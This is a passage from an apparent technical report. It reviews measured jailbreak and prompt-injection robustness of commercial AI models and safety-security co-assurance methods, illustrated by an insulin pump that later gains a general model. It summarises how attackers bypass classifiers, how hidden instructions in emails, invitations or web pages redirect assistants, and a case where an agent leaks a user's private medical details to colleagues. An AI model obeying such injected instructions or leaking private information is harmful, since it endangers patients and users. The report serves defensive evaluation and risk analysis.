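Developers also use known attacks to check repairs. In June 2026, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). This is good evidence that the repair works, but it doesn't show how long a determined user would need to find a different technique.

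Zhou and colleagues counted how often researchers go beyond fixed lists. Of the 20 defences in their review that are supposed to keep a model's behaviour within its rules, five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none. These counts are approximate, because the two people who classified the studies agreed less on this question than on any other. Researchers had tried only 15 of the review's 50 defences on a production service, whereas 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies included tests on one. They had tested most of the other defences only on open models under their own control. In one adaptive study that Zhou and colleagues cite, researchers got past all twelve defences they tried, mostly with success rates above 90%. In the original tests, the rate had been near zero for most of these defences.

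Zhou and colleagues recommend giving testers full knowledge of the defence and reporting how many attempts they made and how much computing they used. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether an unbroken defence was tested for an afternoon or a year.

### Classifiers for weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually detailed public record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes the first version, in which one classifier checks what the user types and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules let the model help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. The classifiers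 cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

A user who automated repeated attempts could still exploit a 4.4% success rate. Anthropic was more concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field, because they pose the greatest risk of real harm. Zhou and colleagues report that testers attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. An improved version increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Because the attack results and these increases come from different versions, they don't show that one system was both that robust and that efficient.

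*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four safeguard designs at Anthropic, starting with one like the 2025 system. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if language models graded it at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

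| Design | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One check on the answer in the context of the question | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| The same check in two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
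| Two stages, the first reading the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The last design applies a formula that needs very little computing to the model's internal activity as it writes, and flags about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious. A separate classifier then examines those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of this pair are less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers. Safety engineers hope for the same benefit when they build a second shutdown channel with a different technology. The design also adds only 3.5% as much computing as the first one.

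Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this last design, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the most robust of the four designs because testers found the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt. It probably is, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the first design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but if discoveries were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

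The results also depend on the testers' skill. No bounty participant found an attack on the third design that worked on all eight questions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero for that design in the table therefore partly reflects the participants' skill, and the same may be true of the zero for the last design.

An attack that defeats a safeguard can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had evaded the first design. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Worse answers are probably less dangerous, so this would make a breach less severe. But the loss varied so much between the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce the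 model's ability less.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several developers' safeguards, which allows some comparison between companies. In AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

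The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure comes from only two systems. The expert defeated the first with a vulnerability that was already public but needed a new attack for the second. The comparison shows that a developer can fix known vulnerabilities and make new ones hard to find, but two systems are too few to establish a rate of progress for the industry.

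AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Its jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a provider shouldn't count on attackers getting poor answers. One of these jailbreaks took an expert only seven hours to develop, about a working day, though AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

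AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though one might expect them to be better at recognising what a user wants. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard capability test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying defences. If that is right, developers can improve protection by working more on defences, but customers can't assume that a newer model is better protected.

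### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

Prompt injection succeeds much more often when attackers can make repeated attempts. In late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these rates would have been 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that some scenarios resist almost all attacks while others fail after a few attempts. Attack success rates against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

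How well a model resists attacks also depends on the task, so a company that tests only one use can miss weaknesses in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

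Newer models have done much better. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, gives Mythos 5 the best result to that point on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the card's coding test, which allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, 0.41% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 lowered the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

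Even if attackers kept to scenarios like the tested ones, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. The attack success rate in coding was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8, but the increase may reflect a tougher test rather than a weaker model. The comparisons of Opus 4.8 with its successors on the same test are more reliable, and they show clear improvement.

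OpenAI and Google have published less data that outsiders can compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included scores on prompt injection benchmarks but did not break them down by type of task or show the effect of repeated attempts. The earlier card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over previous models but no absolute success rates. All three cards describe models from 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

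### Harms that developers guard less

The large increases in the time experts need to jailbreak a model concern biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found the same model much easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI gives two reasons for the difference. The additional models that monitor conversations may cover only one kind of harm, and a developer can block requests more freely where few people have an innocent reason to ask. Even within a defended area, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

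*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreak robustness, found similar unevenness in a broader test of 13 published attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using a standard set of harmful requests. The average success rate ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% for Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues describe a leap in robustness among the newer models, which fits o1-mini and a few others but not Qwen3-235B. That model, released in 2025, averaged 61.8%, almost the same as the 2023 Mistral model. This is consistent with AISI's view that developers' effort matters more than the release date.

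Averages over attack methods also understate what an adaptive user can do. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, methods succeeded 23.2% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 1% to 79.5%. The highest rate is more relevant to such a user than the average. Effective methods also don't have to use many tokens. Across the ten models, a method that used about 900 tokens per attack succeeded 55% of the time, while one that used 444,000 succeeded 58%. The models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed.

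Xu and colleagues also tested five defences on two small models. The strongest defence, which reads the protected model's internal activity, prevented nearly all successful attacks by most methods. Against one method, it prevented only 32% of successful attacks on one model and 46% on the other.

The pharmacy's dose limit falls under expert advice, an area that developers guard less than weapons. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general models whether requests written without any jailbreak were harmful. GPT-4 recognised every weapons request but only 30% of the harmful requests in the "expert advice" category, and no other general model did better there. When Mariaccia and colleagues sent the requests as ordinary questions, Claude 3.7 still answered up to 30% of those it had labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

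Results for ordinary harmful requests have not improved steadily since then. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the results. The Opus 5 system card describes the same effect and compares it with the programming interface, where developers start without those instructions. The pharmacy would use that interface, so it would have to write and test its own instructions.

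*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, notes that resistance to prompt injection had improved again, but identifies the model's tendency to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify as a relative weakness. The pharmacy's imaginary assistant has this kind of defect.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have gained least from advances in safeguards. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't repair a copy on somebody else's computer. Davies estimates that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. AISI sees some promise in removing harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns dangerous skills, but it isn't yet clear how precisely this can work.

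### The cost to honest users

A filter that refused everything would withstand every attack, so a robustness result means little without the rate of wrong refusals. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its latest weapons classifier on real traffic without affecting users, and the classifier flagged 0.05% of requests, according to Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000 of them, though some of those refusals would be correct.

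Filters that developers can buy or download have often blocked too many harmless requests or missed too many harmful ones. Mariaccia and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo caught all the direct weapons requests but also flagged 18.9% of harmless requests. GPT-4, with a simple instruction to classify requests, also caught all the direct weapons requests but flagged only 1.5% of harmless ones. Young found the opposite problem in the LlamaGuard models, which passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

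Cybersecurity is harder to safeguard than weapons, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the safeguards to err on the side of caution. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they sometimes catch harmless requests, on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for weapons questions, since a session may contain many requests and the safeguards cover several topics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the caught requests, which is milder than refusing them. By September, Anthropic had widened the margin of caution for cybersecurity while making fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

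Anthropic reduces wrong refusals for some users by giving approved organisations access to a different model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A hospital's security team could avoid many wrong refusals once Anthropic had approved it, but a student with an innocent question about malware would still have to use Fable and might be refused.

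## How do co-assurance methods analyse accidents and attacks together?

An accident and an attack can cause the same injury, so engineers who analyse them separately may miss how one affects the other. Co-assurance methods are meant to prevent this. They differ in how closely safety and security specialists work together and in where the analysis starts.

Johnson's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security*, uses an insulin pump as an example. The patient enters information such as the last meal, a controller works out the dose, and a motor delivers it. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low, and too little lets it rise too high. In October 2016, researchers disclosed three vulnerabilities in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. It sent messages unencrypted, it was weakly paired with its set-up device, and it could not detect when somebody had recorded a message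 and sent it again. An attacker could therefore make it deliver insulin that the patient had not requested.

### Separate teams, linked teams and one team

At one extreme, the pump's safety and security teams barely communicate. The safety team might rate an overdose as rare because the hardware is reliable, while the security team treats the unencrypted radio as a privacy problem. MERgE's *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (2016), from an industrial research project, reported that engineers still handled safety and security separately.

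At the other extreme, one team or even one person analyses both safety and security. Such a team is more likely to notice that the radio could cause an overdose, but its members have to understand both fields. They also have to reconcile different attitudes to risk, and different timetables if safety work starts months before security work.

As a compromise, some methods keep the safety and security analyses separate but link them. AAMI TIR57, a guide to the security of medical devices, follows the structure of the safety standard ISO 14971 and has three points where the two processes exchange information. Johnson considers three the minimum for certification and would add others, for example where a security measure might create a hazard. IEC TR 63069 links the two analyses mainly by assuming a security environment.

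### Adding threats to the hazard analysis

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) introduced SAHARA, an automotive method that feeds serious threats into an ordinary hazard analysis. Analysts check the system against the STRIDE list of threats, which includes spoofing and tampering. They rate each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker would need and by the harm it could cause. Threats that could endanger life go to the safety engineers, who analyse them alongside malfunctions.

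On the Animas pump, eavesdropping on the radio could be the first step towards an overdose, because an attacker who records a genuine dose command can send it again later. Analysts who rate threats one at a time can easily miss this. They would send a forged dose command to the safety engineers because it could kill, but might leave eavesdropping to the security team as a threat to privacy only.

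Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) starts from the system's components. It extends an older safety method in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects. FMVEA adds vulnerabilities to that list. The pump's list might have one row for a motor that keeps running because a switch is stuck, and another for a radio that accepts forged commands because it doesn't check the sender. Both can cause an overdose, so the engineers can look for one measure that helps against both.

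The method considers one cause at a time, which Johnson identifies as a weakness against attacks with several stages. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a list of 100 failures and vulnerabilities contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Asking which commands are dangerous

STPA-Sec adapts a safety method called systems-theoretic process analysis. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. They then ask when each command would be dangerous. The pump's command to deliver insulin is dangerous if blood sugar is already low, if the command comes too late after a meal, or if delivery goes on too long, and failing to give the command can be dangerous too.

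The engineers use these answers to derive design rules, such as a limit on the total dose in any four hours. The limit works the same way whether the excessive command comes from a typing error, a software fault or an attacker. Johnson quotes the method's developers as saying that "the physical (or proximate) cause of a disruption does not really matter".

The thesis points out that the cause does sometimes matter. The pump's limit has to be high enough for a large meal, so an attacker can still send a meal-sized dose to someone who hasn't eaten. To stop that, the engineers need to know that the radio accepts forged commands, which a study of dose limits alone won't reveal. STPA-Sec also focuses less on stolen information, and one evaluation found it most useful in the early concept stage of development.

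### Joining faults and attacks in one tree

A fault tree starts with a harmful event at the top and works down through its possible causes. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. In the pump example, the fault tree includes the event "pump commanded to infuse more insulin than user intended", and one of its causes is that somebody issues commands maliciously. Johnson connects this cause to the top of an attack tree, whose branches show how somebody could issue such commands through a wire or by radio. The attack tree also shows defences, such as restricting physical access to the wired connection.

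The joined tree makes it easy to see that restricting access to the wire does not block the radio route. It can also show which defences block several routes at once.

The tree is more reliable for identifying routes to harm than for calculating risk. Reliability data may give engineers a probability for a software fault, but not for a malicious command. If an overdose requires both a wrong command and a failed dose check, engineers can multiply the two probabilities only if the events are independent. They are not independent when an attacker can cause both by sending commands and changing the dose limit.

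### Revisiting the safety case

In security-informed safety, analysts start from the argument that a system is safe and ask how an attacker could undermine that argument. The pump's safety case includes the claim that the maker has adequately dealt with commands for too much insulin, with the fault tree as evidence. A reviewer would check whether an attacker could add a cause missing from the tree, defeat a protective measure, or make two supposedly independent failures happen together.

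The 2016 vulnerabilities would undermine this claim, because they let an attacker bypass the defences by radio. The pump has not changed, but its maker now knows the argument was wrong. Some analysts record such findings in the safety case as evidence against the claim.

This approach gives priority to safety. Analysts would notice a stolen password if it could lead to an overdose, but might ignore stolen medical records. They might also overlook how a safety feature could help an attacker, because they look only at how security affects safety.

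### What each method needs to know in advance

All these methods rely on people who already know a good deal about the system. For the pump, they would need roughly the following:

| Method | What the analysts need before they start |
|---|---|
| SAHARA | The pump's parts and connections, and what skill and equipment each attack would take |
| FMVEA | What each component does, how it can fail and where it is vulnerable |
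| STPA-Sec | Who or what gives each command, what feedback they receive, and when the command would be dangerous |
| Attack-fault trees | The harmful event, the possible routes to it, and which causes are independent |
| Security-informed safety case | An existing safety case that states its assumptions and evidence |

Engineers can plausibly gather this information for a pump with a few commands and one main function, but it would be much harder if a general model sent the pump's commands. Even for a simple system, the results depend on the analysts. Gleirscher and colleagues consider heavy reliance on expert opinion the main limitation of structured risk analysis.

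Most of these methods also analyse a system at only one point in its life. If researchers disclose a new vulnerability five years later, somebody has to find out which parts of the analysis are now wrong.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Johnson designed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) partly to solve this problem. It is based on what the thesis calls independent co-assurance, in which the safety and security teams follow linked processes and exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. These exchanges continue after the product goes on sale, when new vulnerabilities are likely to appear.

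The technical part has five steps:

1. The teams agree on shared goals, terms and synchronisation points.
2. Each team plans its own analysis and records what information it lacks.
3. Each team connects its results to the claims they support.
4. The teams link results across the two fields.
5. When something changes, they follow the links and update the affected arguments.

In the first step, the teams can keep their own definitions. A shared dictionary can give both fields' meanings of a word such as "likelihood", as long as it explains how they relate.

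The links in the fourth step are the core of the framework. They describe interaction risks, which are risks in safety or security that are partly caused by the other. A link can be a simple chain, such as a forged message that causes an overdose, or it can join several contributing causes. It can also describe an emergent effect, which arises from a combination of conditions and can't be traced to any one of them.

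Teams using SSAF can still make the links with the earlier methods, and the thesis lists twelve patterns for doing this. SAHARA, for example, can link a vulnerability to a hazard, and FMVEA can link one to a failure. Teams then argue that they have dealt with each interaction risk, using the links as evidence.

If the pump's maker had made these links before October 2016, its security team would have added the newly disclosed vulnerabilities to the attack tree. The team could then have followed the links from the radio to malicious commands, to excess insulin, and to the claim that the maker had dealt with this hazard. Software could have done some of this tracing automatically, but the engineers would still have had to decide whether to repair the pump, warn patients or recall it.

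To help teams find links, SSAF offers questions about eight themes: communication, failure behaviour, recovery, resource use, detection, diversity, timing and trust. Johnson tested them on a published list of hazards and a separate list of threats for infusion pumps, which deliver medicines in hospitals. The test involved labelling each hazard and threat with the relevant themes and linking those that shared a label. This revealed three interaction risks missing from the guidance that supplied the threats:

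- Malware could block access to patients' histories, without which staff often can't treat them.
- Wrongly configured sensors could make the hardware work outside its normal conditions, so that an alarm fails.
- Attackers might target the battery system, which may have weaker protection because a low battery is only a moderate hazard.

The third risk runs from safety to security, so a review that only asked how attacks affect safety could have missed it.

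The number of links between threats and hazards can grow quickly, and one threat matched five hazards. Johnson suggests starting with the most severe hazards. This makes sense when time is short, but it would postpone analysis of the low battery, which might attract an attacker because it is rated only moderate.

### When the two goals conflict

Analysing safety and security together can reveal that a measure for one harms the other. A firewall that blocks unknown messages may also block a command to stop a machine. Extra identity checks can slow an operator. Detailed fault logs help safety engineers, but they may also help an attacker if they are unencrypted, and encrypting them can make them harder to use in an emergency.

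Suppose the pump's maker reacts to the 2016 vulnerabilities by requiring a code for every command. A parent who notices a child's blood sugar falling then has to enter the code to stop the pump. If the maker removes the code from the stop command, an attacker can stop the pump by radio, and the child's blood sugar will eventually rise too high. As a compromise, the maker could require a code for all radio commands but add a stop button on the pump that needs no code. The pump could also sound an alarm if it stayed off too long. This design would protect the patient from a distant attacker, but not from someone close enough to press the button.

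Attackers can also exploit safety features. In Aurora, a US government test, researchers attacked a 27-tonne power generator, which jolted, smoked and exploded in less than four minutes. The attack used the relays meant to stop the generator from connecting to the grid at the wrong moment. Six years later, only two suppliers of such relays offered a device to prevent the attack.

Security specialists want to fix a vulnerability quickly, but a significant change to a safety system may require new certification. Until that is complete, the owner has to choose between keeping a system with a known vulnerability and running new software that nobody has fully checked.

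In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) used car brakes to examine how requirements from separate hazard and threat analyses may interfere with each other or even be impossible to satisfy together. The pump, for example, could not both "reject every command without a valid code" and "always obey the stop command, even if the code system has failed", though each requirement looks sensible in its own team's document.

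Arnaboldi and colleagues use a simple logical model to classify several kinds of interaction, including how system changes affect requirements. Their work extends earlier research on features that function well alone but badly together. They suggest that knowing these kinds of interaction can help engineers revise a design even without writing the requirements in formal logic.

Co-assurance methods can identify conflicts between safety and security without resolving them. In the Architecture Trade-off Analysis Method, stakeholders meet to compare possible designs against scenarios, such as an emergency stop during a cyberattack. The procedure is fair but includes no rule for deciding which goal should take priority. It also takes time, and one two-day exercise still didn't cover every scenario. Johnson acknowledges that SSAF has the same gap. It lists common conflicts but doesn't explain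 how to settle them.

### The argument about people and organisations

A technically sound analysis may still be wrong because the analysts lacked knowledge, time or authority. SSAF therefore adds a separate argument for trusting the technical one. It groups the possible weaknesses under concepts, organisational structure, people, process and tools.

Some of these factors affect the analysis directly. If the pump's maker claims that a radio attack is very difficult, it matters whether the analyst knows anything about radio attacks. Other factors act indirectly, through company policy, culture, cost or law. A company that refuses to pay for a radio specialist may be unable to support its claim, even if its staff fill in the forms carefully.

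Keeping this argument separate makes it easier to see whether a problem requires more analysis, as with a missing attack route, or a decision by management, as with a missing specialist. The framework includes questions for finding such gaps.

Johnson applied the questions to the safety and security principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The safety principles refer to a safety case and the security principles to a security plan, but it was unclear what a site operator should do if one required a process to stop and the other required it to continue. Only the safety principles include an instruction for designers to make safety and security measures support each other.

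At a workshop with 12 of the regulator's inspectors, it emerged that a safety case tended to have a clear owner, whereas the person who had to carry out a security plan had often not written it. A synchronisation point works only if someone there has the authority to accept a risk or pay for a change.

### What the partial evaluation found

Johnson evaluated parts of SSAF in seven small case studies, including the one with the nuclear regulator. None tested the whole framework on a full industrial project.

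Johnson identified six synchronisation points in the existing safety process of a European rail signalling project. The project's head of safety found the analysis informative but said that security staff needed to be involved. Johnson identified seven synchronisation points in another study, which examined how organisations investigate incidents. Johnson did this work alone, so the studies don't show whether two busy teams could agree on the points or use them.

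The inspectors' feedback was mostly positive. They thought SSAF would increase contact between the two fields, but worried that it depended on users' communication skills and could create too much work for small projects. Some asked for simpler models.

Two studies involved researchers who had not developed the framework, although Johnson had trained them. One study linked attacks on a hospital infusion pump, which had AI-based decision support, to the hazards in the pump's safety case. The thesis shows four of these attack paths, whose starting points include network access and corrupted training data, and all four can lead to incorrect treatment. The researcher didn't follow the framework strictly, which suggests that linking the two analyses can be useful without the full procedure.

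These studies are reasonable evidence that SSAF helps people find connections and gaps. They don't show how many it misses, or whether the resulting systems are safer. Johnson also compared SSAF with seven other approaches on five capabilities, and only SSAF had all five. But Johnson designed SSAF and did the scoring, working from published descriptions. In the thesis, Johnson makes only a "small claim" that SSAF produces arguments that hold up better when conditions change.

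There was also little evidence for co-assurance in general. *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* (Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) reviewed work on nuclear plants, cars and railways and found no mature approach that engineers could easily adopt. It also found no practical confirmation that combining safety and security work reduces effort or cost, and no practical guidelines for measuring whether it does.

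Johnson describes an ideal test in which one team uses SSAF and another uses a different approach. If both teams analysed the same pump, researchers could count the interaction risks each team found, the hours it spent, and how quickly it identified the affected safety claims after a new vulnerability was disclosed.

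## What happens when co-assurance methods are applied to a general model?

Suppose the maker of the insulin pump adds a general model to the patient's phone app. The model answers questions about food, exercise and illness. It has access to recent blood sugar readings, reads web pages when the patient asks it to, and can propose a change of dose, which the patient accepts or rejects with a tap. This is a fair test of the co-assurance methods because they could plausibly handle the pump on its own.

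### Scoring a jailbreak

A security team usually rates how feasible each attack is before deciding which to deal with first. The car standard ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the rating method to the analyst but gives three examples in an annex. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the scores for the most detailed of these, in which the analyst picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points:

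| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

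More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

Suppose two jailbreaks each make the pump's model propose a dose it should never propose. Anyone can copy the first from a forum, while the second took an expert four months to find with a laptop, an ordinary account and public information.

| Factor | Known jailbreak | New jailbreak, for its discoverer | New jailbreak, once shared |
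|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and rating | 0, high | 23, low | 0, high |

Sharing the jailbreak raises the rating from low to high, even though the pump, the model and its safeguards stay the same. If the team considers an overdose severe, the risk value rises from 3 to 5, the maximum on the scale that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) applies to cars.

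The scale also has an odd gap. An expert who needs a month scores 4 + 6 = 10, which is still rated high. If the expert needs one more day, the total jumps to 23 and the rating drops straight to low. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) also reaches a high rating in a worked example with an expert, 14 days, standard equipment, public information and unlimited opportunity.

The scores therefore wouldn't reflect most of the progress described earlier. AISI's expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak a later one, but both attacks would score 6. Testers needed 30 hours to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's most robust weapons classifier, which might add one more point. This scoring is harsh on the developers, but it may be reasonable for a pump that a patient will wear for years.

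Knowledge, opportunity and equipment account for 30 of the scale's 57 points. These factors can make an attack on a locked control unit rate as very difficult, but they add few points for a public model, because anyone with an account can practise on it at any time with a laptop.

Points for secret knowledge can also disappear when somebody finds a way to do without it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows this on a simulated lane-keeping system. The attack learned a sensor's normal behaviour from recorded traffic instead of the maker's design data. It pushed the car 1.25 metres sideways and out of its lane, while none of the seven monitors tested raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. It scored 13 fewer points than a similarly effective attack based on inside knowledge, which moved the rating from low to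 high.

The standard's formula gave this attack the same risk value as four cruder ones that the monitors caught easily, so ud din and Ahmed proposed adding measured detection rates to the formula. A pump maker could likewise account for how often the provider's filters catch each jailbreak. The benefit might not last, because adaptive users would move to jailbreaks the filters miss.

### Rating the person who copies the attack

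Breier and Hou found the same effect of publication in car hardware. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that a software update is genuine. It scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for someone who repeats the published method on their own unit, so its feasibility rating rises from very low to high. The certification scheme for smart cards scores finding an attack separately from reusing it, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. Breier and Hou recommend basing the rating on the person who copies the attack, unless evidence shows that every unit requires the hard work again. They point out that cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives methods and secrets time to spread.

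This advice is prudent for the pump too, but nearly every jailbreak would then be rated highly feasible, so the team would have to decide which matters most by impact alone.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) comes close to applying co-assurance methods to a general model by adapting the car standard to Google's Gemini assistants. It rates 14 attack scenarios that begin with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file containing hidden instructions. Its likelihood score averages the five factors above and a sixth, how much help the attacker needs from the victim. It rates every threat "very likely" except phishing, which it rates "likely" because the victim has to hand over personal details.

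Differences in impact therefore accounted for nearly all the variation in the threats' risk ratings. Nassi and colleagues rated opening a victim's windows as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and switching on the boiler as moderate. They judged 73% of the threats to pose a high to critical risk. After Google added defences such as asking users to confirm sensitive actions, they estimated that the risk could fall to between very low and medium. That estimate depends on how well the defences resist attackers who know about them, which a rating can't establish.

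The car standard rates harm to road users, so, as Breier and Hou note, owners who attack their own cars can seem to be out of scope. If the pump's maker followed the same practice, its security team might leave out a patient who gets a dangerous dose by manipulating the model, because that patient is both attacker and victim. A carmaker's safety team might likewise leave out a driver who commits feature abuse.

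A planned supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, adds targeted attack feasibility, the rating a product should have once its protections are in place. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected it in early 2026, but Breier and Hou described it in October as still under publication. A model provider might promise the pump's maker a target of "low", but the model would no longer meet that target once somebody posted a working jailbreak.

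### Dangerous commands without a list of attacks

STPA-Sec copes much better with the new part, because it starts from commands that would be dangerous whoever or whatever caused them. The model can send the pump only one kind of command, a proposed change of dose. The method's standard questions about that command produce entries such as these:

| What goes wrong with the proposal | Example |
|---|---|
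| The model makes it when it shouldn't | More insulin while blood sugar is already low |
| The model fails to make it | No reduction before a long run |
| It comes at the wrong time | The right dose for a meal, two hours after the meal |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | An increase for an illness continues after recovery |

A jailbreak, a hidden instruction on a recipe page, a patient's typing error or an ordinary mistake by the model could each cause the first entry. The analysts could write this table before the maker had chosen a model, and a new jailbreak wouldn't add a row. The pump's existing dose limit would also apply to the model's proposals.

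*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies co-assurance methods to an agent, a model that can act through software tools. The agent resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, but a malicious instruction could cause the same leak.

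The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values, and how the agent could damage it. They turned the results into precise rules, such as never emailing private details of an event to people who aren't attending it. They then ran a computer check on a formal model of the agent, which quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, within the limited sequences of actions it explored. This evidence is preliminary because they had not yet enforced the rules on a working agent.

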